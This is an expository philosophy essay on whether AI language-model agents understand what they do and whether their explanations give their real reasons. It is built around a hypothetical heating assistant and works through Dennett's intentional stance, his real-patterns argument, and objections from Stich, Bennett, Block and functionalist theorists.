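# Whether an AI system understands what it does, and whether it can know why it acts

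## An assistant that anticipates and explains: the two questions

The central component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. Companies and researchers now also connect these models to calendars, price feeds and household devices, so that their output causes actions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand anything, and about whether the reasons they give for their actions are the real ones. This disagreement stems from an older dispute in the philosophy of mind over what it takes for anything to have thoughts about the world.

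In a hypothetical example, a heating assistant runs on a language model and has access to a resident's calendar, the weather forecast and the price of electricity. One Tuesday it turns the heating on at four, while she is still out, although she never asked it to. When she comes in and asks why the heating is on, the assistant replies, "You come back cold from your walk."

Similar systems exist. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes an agent that fetches electricity prices and calendar events before it schedules appliances. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026), Jonah, Moses and colleagues tested another agent with five language models, using British half-hourly prices and weather forecasts. Their agent schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, but only when the resident asks. The invented assistant goes further by acting on a need that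 nobody has stated.

At least three different things could have made the heating come on. The assistant might have copied a schedule, since the heating had come on at four on many past Tuesdays. It might have turned the heating on because electricity was cheap at four. Or it might have an internal state, based on the calendar and the forecast, that represents her being cold when she gets home, and that state might have led to the command. The resident cannot tell which of these happened, because in each case she gets the same warm room and the same explanation. The difference would show if she spent the week at her sister's and the calendar said so. An assistant that copied the schedule would heat the empty house at four, one that followed the price would heat it whenever electricity was cheap, and one that responded to her being cold would leave the heating off.

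Knowing whether the assistant understands her need doesn't tell us whether it knows why it acted, or vice versa. The two questions are easy to confuse because, between people, a remark like "you come back cold" would count as evidence on both.

An assistant might have a detailed internal picture of the resident, including where she is, how cold the afternoon is and how long the radiators need, but turn on the heating this particular Tuesday only because the tariff was cheap. Its sentence about the walk would then describe her correctly but give the wrong reason for the heating. Another assistant might merely copy past Tuesdays but keep a log. Asked why it turned on the heating, it looks up the log and replies that the heating always comes on at four on Tuesdays. That answer gives the correct cause, although nothing in the system relates to her being cold.

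In a more awkward, intermediate case, the inner state did cause the act, but the explanation came from patterns in the model's training text. That text is full of people explaining why they turned the heating on, and the model replies with the sort of thing they tend to say. The reply names the right cause more or less by luck. It is a faithful explanation, meaning that it correctly names what determined the behaviour, but not an introspective report, which would have to come from the state it describes.

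Working systems also sometimes act against their own explanations. In some of the failures that Jonah and colleagues identified, a model explained a deadline correctly and then committed a schedule that broke it. They recommend that a separate, conventional program check every schedule before any device switches on. Their result doesn't show what inside the model picked the bad schedule, but it suggests that a model's correct statement of a constraint is weak evidence that the constraint governed its action.

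### How a language model becomes an assistant

The three possible causes would be in different parts of such a system, and locating them requires some knowledge of how it works. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates these lists through many layers, adding information from earlier tokens to each list. Training starts with large amounts of existing text. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal parameters, its weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In a second phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers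 more likely. Software turns the model's text into action by treating some of it as commands. The model of Jonah and colleagues can request the day's 48 half-hourly prices, a weather forecast or the cheapest window for a given appliance. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model commits a start time or reports that no schedule fits. Such a system is an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

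Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three things that people call the memory of such a product: what the weights hold, what is currently in the input, and what the product stores outside the model and inserts when it seems relevant. A record of past Tuesdays would most likely be in the outside store, while the tariff would arrive in the input as the result of a price request. A state representing that she is cold would have to be a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. When she asks "why?", the model responds with further prediction of the same kind. It can work from the text from four o'clock if the software kept it, but otherwise it has little beyond its general knowledge of why people heat their homes.

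### What an inner state is about

If a state stands for her being cold, it is about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a technical term that covers far more than intending to do things. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes it as aboutness: a belief can be about icebergs, whereas an iceberg is not about anything. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, as when people believed in Poseidon. Similarly, the assistant's state, if it has one, could be about her being cold on a day when she took a taxi home and is warm.

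Some things are about other things only because people use them that way. A printed sentence is about Napoleon's exile on Elba because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use it to talk about him. This is called derived intentionality, and the word "walk" in the resident's calendar has it too. On the traditional view, derived intentionality comes entirely from the original intentionality of minds. On this view, when Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, the content of his thought does not depend on how anyone interprets him.

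Dennett tests the distinction on an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and occasionally a worthless slug does too. The owners' purposes, rather than anything in the machine, make the quarter the right trigger and the slug a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal as the quarter, and a drinks company there chooses it because it accepts that coin, the same physical state now detects Panamanian money, and American quarters become the mistakes.

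Few philosophers would object to this as a description of a drinks machine, but they disagree about whether it also applies to people. Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Fred Dretske and others hold that there is a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. Dennett holds that people differ from the machine in this respect only in being far more complicated. He argues that a shopping list in someone's head has exactly the same status as one on paper. If he is right, the fact that the heating assistant's states have only derived intentionality does not count against it, because the same is true of the resident's thoughts. If he is wrong, we still need to ask what gives people original intentionality and whether a machine could have it, and philosophers who believe in original intentionality disagree about that.

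### Understanding a sentence, a situation and an explanation

The word "understand" covers several abilities, and the assistant could have some without the others. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) distinguish shallow from deep understanding, using the example of a sentence about a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader who takes in only the words and grammar has a shallow understanding, which becomes deep when the reader works out how he did it, perhaps with a knife or by pressing the pieces together. They hypothesize that the brain's language areas achieve only shallow understanding and pass information to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. One piece of evidence is that the language areas respond about as strongly to grammatical nonsense as to plausible sentences. The paper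 offers early language models such as GPT-2, from 2019, as the clearest case of a system with only shallow understanding, but notes that it is still disputed how much meaning a system can in principle draw from the statistics of language.

*Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) describes understanding a situation as building a representation of the objects in it, their properties and relations, and what results from them. The assistant needs only the sentence "back from my walk at five" to tell when she will be back. To understand the situation, it would also have to represent a person outdoors in the cold, a house that has cooled since morning, radiators that take time to warm up, and the room she will walk into.

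On explanation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher Alison Hills that a person can accept a "because" claim on someone's word with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. Such a person can't do anything with the connection. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. An assistant that understood "the heating is on because you come back cold" could work out what follows if the resident drives instead of walking, or if the afternoon turns mild. Some philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, think that abilities like these are nothing special and that ordinary knowledge already involves them. The same entry cites Carl Hempel's warning that a poor explanation can still give the questioner a sense of having understood. Even if the resident finds the reply about her walk entirely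 satisfying, that has no bearing on whether it is correct.

An assistant's ability to define its terms is also weak evidence that it understands them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at producing or editing an example. They misjudged whether an example fitted a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the rates are out of date, but the reasoning behind the test is less dated. Exams work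 on people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, so someone who can define a haiku can generally recognise one. Whether the same inference is safe for a machine depends on whether its misunderstandings follow the human pattern, which has to be established separately.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding by what happens inside a model. A model has conceptual understanding if a single internal state responds to the many different ways text can present the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it links such states into facts and keeps track as the facts change. It has principled understanding if it has found a compact rule behind a mass of separate facts. For the heating assistant, these might be a state for being cold, the fact that she is out in the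 cold today, and a general rule about how long a person or a house takes to warm up, which the assistant may well lack even if it has the concept of cold.

### Consciousness, and the positions in the dispute

Whether the assistant understands is a different question from whether it has conscious experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives a practical reason for separating the two questions. Psychologists routinely discuss unconscious perception and attitudes, and they explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious.

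Some thinkers reject this separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the theory that all aboutness derives at least in part from conscious experience. In Searle's version, a belief that someone holds but isn't currently thinking about has its content only because it is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. If this theory is right, an assistant without experience has no thoughts about the resident, however well it times the heating, and we can't settle whether it understands until we know whether it is conscious. The opposite view, separatism, treats aboutness and experience as wholly distinct.

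The main positions disagree about what would settle whether the assistant understands her need. According to Dennett's account of the intentional stance, the assistant has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. On a functional account, understanding depends on what inner states do, so the assistant understood her need if a state with the right causes and effects led to the command at four o'clock. Lin holds that current models have functional understanding in limited domains but not the human kind. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, but no decisive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also require. On the deflationary view, which Beckmann and Queloz describe but oppose, a language model matches statistical patterns among words and grasps nothing behind them.

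Others look beyond the model's internal organisation. Those who press the problem of symbol grounding object that, inside the model, the word "cold" connects only with other words. Their best-known illustration is Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Defenders of embodiment hold that understanding requires a body that senses and acts. Stronger versions of this view also require that the body has to keep itself alive. The heating assistant has nothing of its own at stake in the temperature, since it runs equally well in a freezing house.

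## Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) approached belief through prediction. When the resident thinks "it must have seen the walk in my calendar", she explains the assistant's behaviour as she would a considerate flatmate's. Dennett asked what must be true of a system for such explanations to work. His first example was a chess computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent could try to predict the computer's next move.

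From the physical stance, a chess computer's opponent would predict its move from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, following the electrical energy through every circuit. That would work in principle, but nobody could do it. People mostly take this stance towards a computer when it has broken down, as when they say it won't start because it isn't plugged in. Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that each part will do its job. A typist who knows that a bell rings near the end of each line can predict the bell without knowing how the metal parts inside work. From the intentional stance, the opponent also assumes that the design is good, so the machine will pick the best move given its goals, the rules and its information about the board. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers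 to predict without the intentional stance.

We can take any of the three stances toward the heating assistant. An electrician takes the physical stance when he says that the heating will stay off because a fuse has blown. A programmer who knows the software can predict from the design stance that it will fetch the day's prices before the model chooses a start time. Neither can work out from billions of weights whether the heating will come on at four next Tuesday. The resident can make a decent guess from the intentional stance, by asking what an agent would do if it wanted her to be warm and had read her calendar.

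### From a calendar entry to a prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. We decide to treat the system as a rational agent, then work out first which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

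Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a system beliefs in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People in a room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they normally don't, because they have no interest in it. On Tuesday afternoon, the assistant's experience consists of the text in its input. From the calendar, the forecast and past records, it can learn that the resident is out walking until five, that it is close to freezing, and that the radiators need an hour, so we attribute these beliefs to it. We don't attribute a belief about how many calendar entries begin with a "D", which the text would supply but which has no bearing on its interests, or a belief that the resident has lost a glove, which nothing in the text indicates.

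We attribute desires in the same way. People's basic desires are for survival, comfort, food, the absence of pain and a few other things, and mentioning one of these usually ends a series of "why?" questions. The assistant has no biological needs, so we go by what people built and bought it for, which is presumably to keep her comfortable, save money and follow her instructions. Other desires follow as means to these ends. If the assistant wants the room warm at five and believes the radiators need an hour, it should want the heating on at four, so we predict that it does.

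On Dennett's account, a false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mainly of true beliefs. On the day the resident takes a taxi home, the assistant wrongly believes that she will be cold because it knows that the calendar lists "walk", that the calendar is usually correct and that nobody has told it otherwise. Dennett guesses that the simple rule would cover more than 90% of a person's beliefs, although he doubts that anyone could agree on how to count them.

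The procedure predicts that the house will be cold during the week she is at her sister's. Dennett observed in 1971 that when such a prediction fails, we first suspect that the agent lacked some information or weighed its goals differently than we thought, before we conclude that it is irrational. If the heating comes on anyway, the software may have failed to load the new calendar entries, for example. If the house is still warm after we have ruled out such explanations, we stop attributing beliefs and desires and predict from the design stance that the heating comes on at four on Tuesdays. An assistant that followed the price would be a slightly better candidate for the intentional stance, since we could attribute a desire for cheap heat to it, but a one-line rule about the tariff would predict its behavior equally well.

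Dennett also warns against reading too much into words. A customer who orders baked beans and is asked "How many?" has to name a number, although he had none in mind. Language often makes people commit to something more exact than they had thought or wanted, and this makes it tempting to imagine beliefs as sentences stored in the head. The assistant's "You come back cold from your walk" is also an exact sentence. Even if it correctly explains why the heating came on, the assistant may not have contained anything so definite at four o'clock.

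### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" has beliefs in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people nearly all the time, on most other mammals, and to some extent on fish, spiders and even clams. It also has some success with plants. For example, a gardener in a place with late spring storms should choose apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Dennett concedes that some of these attributions are only metaphors or worse, but he refuses to begin by separating the real believers from the rest because he thinks anyone who tried would end up doing it by decree.

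Dennett's thesis would be useless if it counted everything as a believer, and he uses the lectern he is speaking from to argue that it doesn't. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The lectern is not a believer, because the strategy gives us no predictions that we did not already have. A version of the assistant that had only ever turned on the heating at four on Tuesdays would be in much the same position. The resident could describe it as thoughtful, but the description wouldn't help her to predict anything.

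This test seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is, an objection that Dennett takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who know physics so well that they can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without having to think of anyone as a buyer or a seller. If we count as believers only because there is no other practical way to predict us, we would not be believers for the Martians.

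Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. They don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to bring a bottle of wine. The human immediately predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating every turn and touch of the brakes, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

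Something similar could be true of the heating. The resident might write "walk" or "up the hill till five" in her calendar, or tell the assistant aloud, and the assistant might send its command to a boiler or a heat pump. An observer who followed every transistor would predict each of these cases correctly without noticing that in all of them the assistant heats the house for someone who will come home cold. Dennett says that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

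### When a pattern is real

Ten years later, Dennett (1991) made this claim more exact in *Real Patterns*, using printed dots. He had a program print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, a pattern he calls bar code. It also added varying amounts of random noise to the frames. Frame D is almost clean, frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

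Dennett decides whether bar code is really present in a frame by considering how much information it would take to send the frame to someone else. Sending the colour of every dot always works and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defines a series as random if no description of it is significantly shorter than the series itself. If one exists, the series has a pattern. Frame D has a pattern, because "bar code, except for the following dots" takes far fewer than 900 bits. For frame F, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing. Sending just the letter "F" doesn't help either, because a general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and such names are 900 bits long.

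The arithmetic for the noisier frames is less obvious than Dennett's examples suggest. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the roughly 225 exceptions in a frame with 25% noise would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send every dot. But there are shorter ways to encode the errors. If each dot independently has a probability p of being the wrong colour, then by information theory the best code needs on average 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). For p = 0.25 this is about 730 bits, so a short description of the bars can be added while keeping the total under 900. At p = 0.5 the errors alone take the full 900 bits, and there is no longer a pattern. Dennett's definition covers cases like the 25% frame, since it requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

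Often we don't care about the exceptions. The description "bar code with 25% noise" fits both frames A and C, although they differ in many dots. It gives up some accuracy to be much simpler. Dennett thinks we make the same trade when we explain people by their beliefs, and that engineers make it when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

His next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each either on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, but people who watch it soon start talking about larger objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears a little further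 along the diagonal, and an "eater" can destroy a glider within four ticks. Predictions about gliders are quick to make but not entirely reliable, because stray debris may get in the way.

Such parts could in principle form a computer that runs any program, including a chess program. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need 10¹³ cells by one estimate, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who recognised the chess game in what otherwise looks like a haze of dots could predict what came next by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess player is a real pattern by Dennett's definition, even though nothing in this world is hidden and its one rule determines everything that happens.

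The same behaviour can therefore contain more than one real pattern. Suppose the resident thinks the assistant wants to keep her warm, and treats the occasional hour of heating in an empty house as noise. Her brother thinks it wants cheap heat, and treats the expensive afternoons as noise. If both would make money by betting on what the assistant does next, and neither could use the other's successes to improve their own predictions, Dennett would say that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact decides which desire the assistant really has. He accepts this for people too, even where two interpretations disagree about whether a woman called Ella will kill herself.

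But the cause of a particular act can still be discovered. Dennett grants that a close enough study of the moments before Ella's act would favour one of the predictions, though it would involve switching from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. An engineer might likewise find out what led to the command on a particular day, even if nothing settles what the assistant wants in general.

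Dennett also argues that patterns of belief have causal effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the size of the crowd depends more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on the colour of its letters. If the heating changes whenever the resident's plans change, but not when she only words them differently, then "because she would come home cold" is a causal explanation that an experiment could refute.

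### A thermostat with eyes and ears

Dennett argues in *True Believers* that the inside of the system still matters a great deal. His example is an ordinary thermostat, which is about as simple as an intentional system can be. He credits it, half in jest, with some half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Then he takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Someone could connect the same mechanism to other devices and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its inner state amounts only to the belief that some A is too F, and that doing K will make it less so. That state is about the boiler only because the thermostat is connected to it.

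Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. We add some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Besides switching the boiler on and off, it can now choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. An eye that can do more than detect shivering requires a vastly more complicated interior, and the other additions make it more complicated still.

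The state that used to mean only "A is too F" now arises from the sight of shivering people, from complaints and from inferences about the season, and it leads to orders for oil as well as a command to the boiler. The device would no longer work if it were connected to a water tank, because a tank contains no shivering or complaining people, and ordering oil wouldn't raise the water level. Each added link rules out some of the things the inner states could be about. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. Dennett says that at this point the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, because we can't think of any other setting in which it would work.

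Such a device and its surroundings constrain each other. In any given state, the device works properly only in a very specific environment. If someone moves it, its sensors detect the change and it enters a different state that suits the new place. According to Dennett, this two-way constraint is what people mean when they say that a system represents its environment, and an inner feature is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. Representation does not suddenly begin at any point between the thermostat and a human being.

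Even a person's inner organisation does not fully determine what their beliefs are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call water has a different chemical composition. If you changed places with your double overnight, neither of you would notice. Which liquid your beliefs are about therefore depends partly on where you are, just as which boiler a thermostat's beliefs are about depends partly on where it is. But your Twin Earth has to be an almost perfect copy of Earth, whereas a thermostat could be moved to a setting as different as a railway engine and still work.

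The heating assistant falls somewhere in between. It has several ways of learning about the cold, and it would be hard to use it to drive a train, because entries such as "walk, back at five" would make no sense there. But nearly everything reaches it as text. A developer could feed it the calendar and forecasts of a house that does not exist, and it might issue exactly the same commands. To deceive the improved thermostat, the developer would also have to forge the sight and sound of shivering people. By Dennett's standard, a camera in the hall or the ability to ask the resident how she feels would make the assistant more useful and also give us better reason to say that its states are about her being cold.

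### Is it only "as if"?

By 1981 Dennett was calling belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. Many readers instead take him to mean that a machine merely behaves as if it had beliefs, and his early wording encourages that reading. In 1971 he wrote that we find it convenient to treat the chess computer "as if it had beliefs and desires", and he added that his definition did not mean that it really had them. He later admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading and wanted to discourage it.

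In 1991 Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open. Dennett can define other points just as exactly, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is useless, but centres of gravity help to describe real forces, which is a good reason to take them seriously. He thinks beliefs deserve to be taken seriously for a similar reason, and calls his position mild realism.

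Jerry Fodor held the much stronger view that beliefs are real only if the pattern in our behaviour reflects a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks this might be true but isn't guaranteed. To show why, he used a different process to make a second set of bar-code frames. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, then repeatedly picked small groups of dots at random and gave each group the colour of its majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although the process included no instruction to print bars. Similarly, an assistant might act very consistently on the resident's need without any inner item corresponding to the sentence "she will be cold".

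Dennett disagrees with Richard Rorty, who, as Dennett reads him, thinks that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett replies that astrologers also see patterns, but nobody has ever become rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others.

Stephen Stich is the best-known critic of the earlier version. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), an essay that first appeared in the early 1980s, he charges Dennett with instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only devices for calculating what someone will do. He has good evidence, since Dennett had described beliefs in the 1970s as "idealized fictions". Stich also explains that the view was attractive because it makes belief depend only on predictability, which protects the idea of a responsible agent from discoveries about how people's minds work. If having a belief required a certain kind of program, psychologists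 might discover that people's programs differ too much for them to share any beliefs, and that idea would be in danger.

Dennett later answered part of this charge. Unlike a fiction, an attribution of belief can be wrong, because it can fail as a prediction. The improved thermostat also shows that a system needs a great deal of inner structure to have detailed beliefs. But Dennett never withdrew the claim that predictive success is all there is to believing, and in 1991 he declined to say whether his view was a sort of realism or instrumentalism. The worry persists in recent work on AI. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's method to identify artificial agents, but expects many people to find it too interpretivist because it makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. List prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent.

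Stich also objects to the assumption of rationality. With the intentional stance, we work out what a system ought to believe and do, but real people forget things, contradict themselves and fail to see what follows from what they know. Dennett replies that we only start by assuming perfect rationality, then revise downwards as the evidence requires. When someone's beliefs are badly confused, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. I find this reply reasonable for occasional lapses, but it has a drawback.

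The more we revise the beliefs we attribute to a system, the less the intentional stance predicts, and Dennett said in 1971 that we end up back at the design stance if a system is sufficiently irrational. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, broke it, and then recognised that it had done so. From the intentional stance, it is unclear what the model believed. If an assistant produced many such cases, they would undermine the claim that it has beliefs, as well as our account of what those beliefs are.

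### The two-bitser and original intentionality

Dennett calls the drinks machine that went to Panama the "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) uses it to argue that human thoughts get their meaning much as the machine's states do. The machine's states get theirs from its owners' purposes, and in living things natural selection takes the owners' place. A frog's reaction to small dark objects can be about flies because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. People are products of the same process, so Dennett concludes that their intentionality is also derived. On this view, the assistant's states get their meaning from engineers, the engineers' states get theirs from evolution, and nothing in this chain has original intentionality.

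Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, thought Dennett gave evolution too large a role. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) considers an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets a piece of bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have believed, correctly, that it was catching something small and dark. Dennett would decide by asking why the behaviour evolved, whereas Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is trying to catch flies, and the bark was a mistake. The two-bitser has no other behaviour, which makes it a poor model for an animal.

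Bennett's method also works on the day of the taxi. We could say that the assistant wrongly believed the resident would be cold, or that it rightly believed the calendar said "walk". If a message that she has taken a taxi makes it delay the heating, and a message that she is soaked makes it start sooner, then it was tracking how cold she would be, and the calendar entry was only evidence of that. We can find this out without knowing what its makers intended.

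### One mechanism, or a very large table

Bennett's main objection is to the thermostat. He proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite episodes that have nothing simpler in common. An animal that smells, hears or sees signs of food and then runs, swims or climbs to get it meets the condition, because in each episode it does something likely to bring it food, and the episodes have nothing simpler in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the condition, as does a thermostat, because in each case a single mechanism accounts for all the behaviour. An assistant that copied past Tuesdays or followed the price would fail for the same reason.

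*Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett 1993), a short reply to Bennett and another critic, concentrates on evolution, so Dennett's answer on the thermostat has to come from *True Believers*. There he says that a thermostat differs from us only in degree, though by a very great degree. Bennett agrees that it is a matter of degree but thinks that some things are too low on the scale to count as believers at all. He also quotes Dennett as accepting that having a much too simple mechanical explanation counts against explaining a thing's behaviour in terms of beliefs. They therefore disagree about whether to call a thermostat a very poor believer or not a believer at all, but they hardly disagree about what would make the heating assistant a good one.

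Ned Block raised an objection in 1981 that is harder to answer. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. An observer taking the intentional stance could predict the machine's behaviour as well as an intelligent person's, yet it only looks up replies. Block concluded that the only intelligence involved is the programmers', and that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent.

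In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the practical reply that a modest increase in what a system has to deal with, say ten per cent more inputs, tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. A table for the heating assistant would need 10⁴⁸ rows to cover 48 half-hourly prices with only ten possible levels each, even without calendar entries. Any real system that copes with so much variety in a small space must be using general principles instead of a list, which is why Dennett thinks we can learn something about a system's internal workings from its predictability.

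This shows that nobody will build the table, but not that the table would lack beliefs if somebody did. If predictability is all there is to believing, the table would have beliefs. Bennett's condition does not clearly exclude it either, because the rows share no simple mechanism that links one kind of input to one kind of output, and the programmers' purposes explain why the rows fit together. Dennett could accept the result and say that our intuitions about impossible machines are weak evidence.

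Dennett had already accepted something similar in an example that Stich discusses. Two robots, Ruth and Sally, behave as a woman named Mary would. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions in a quite different way. Dennett ascribes Mary's beliefs to both robots. Block's machine is an extreme version of Sally, and anyone who denies that it understands language has to say what kind of inner process understanding would require.

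## Functional accounts: understanding as the work inner states do

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role in a system: what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it brings about. What the system is made of makes no difference, so a brain and a computer could in principle have the same belief. Dennett would agree with this. Functionalists can still disagree with him about Ruth and Sally, the two robots that behave alike but run very different programs. He attributes Mary's beliefs to both robots, whereas a functionalist can say that only Ruth has them, if nothing in Sally plays the right role.

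The same disagreement can arise over the heating assistant. In an ordinary winter, the resident walks every Tuesday and electricity is usually cheap at four, so an assistant that copies past Tuesdays, one that follows the tariff and one that represents her being cold will all turn on the heating at the same time. Dennett can still tell them apart by what they would do in the week she is at her sister's. But suppose the developer gets complaints about heated empty houses. He gives the copying assistant a rule that keeps the heating off when the calendar says "sister", then adds similar rules for taxis and mild afternoons, until in every case he can think of it issues the same commands as the assistant that represents her being cold. Then he does the same for the one that follows the tariff.

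The intentional stance now works about equally well on all three assistants, so Dennett would have little reason to attribute different beliefs to them. But only one has an internal state that can be produced by the calendar, the forecast or a message from her, and that leads to the command in every case. If understanding her need requires such a state, the two patched assistants don't understand it.

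In practice, the difference would probably show up eventually. If she writes that she is going to stand through a football match in the snow, the developer may have no rule for that, while a state for being cold could still become active. But functionalists don't have to rely on such slips, because they hold that a belief is one of the causes of behaviour, and a system either contains that cause or doesn't.

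### Everyday psychology or the science of the mind

Functionalism doesn't settle whether a machine has beliefs until someone specifies the role a state must play to count as a belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose table lists what it does and which state it enters next for every combination of state and input. His account allows for machine beliefs but doesn't specify which states would be beliefs.

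David Lewis proposed in 1972 to take the roles of mental states from the platitudes of everyday psychology. For example, news that a friend is walking in the frost or is soaked tends to make someone believe that she will be cold, and news that she has taken a taxi tends to remove this belief. Someone who believes that she will be cold and wants her to be comfortable tends to warm the house. We can replace the mental words with variables. There is a state x that news of frost or a soaking produces and news of a taxi removes, and a state y such that x and y together lead to heating the house. This is a Ramsey sentence, written ∃x∃y T(x, y), where T stands for the platitudes without their mental words. Whatever states make it true are the belief and the desire. Lewis would use all the platitudes at once, so that each state has many links to others.

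The patched assistants seem to fail this test because they have many separate rules and no x. A defender could still define x as "one of the rules for cold days is active", so functionalists also need to restrict what counts as a single state.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Lewis's version to what they call language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using a version of GPT-3.5. Each villager has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants, and the program gives the important ones to the model, which plans the villager's next day. One villager, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every other resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude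 that on Lewis's version such agents have beliefs and desires more or less directly, because their designers made the sentences work as the platitudes describe.

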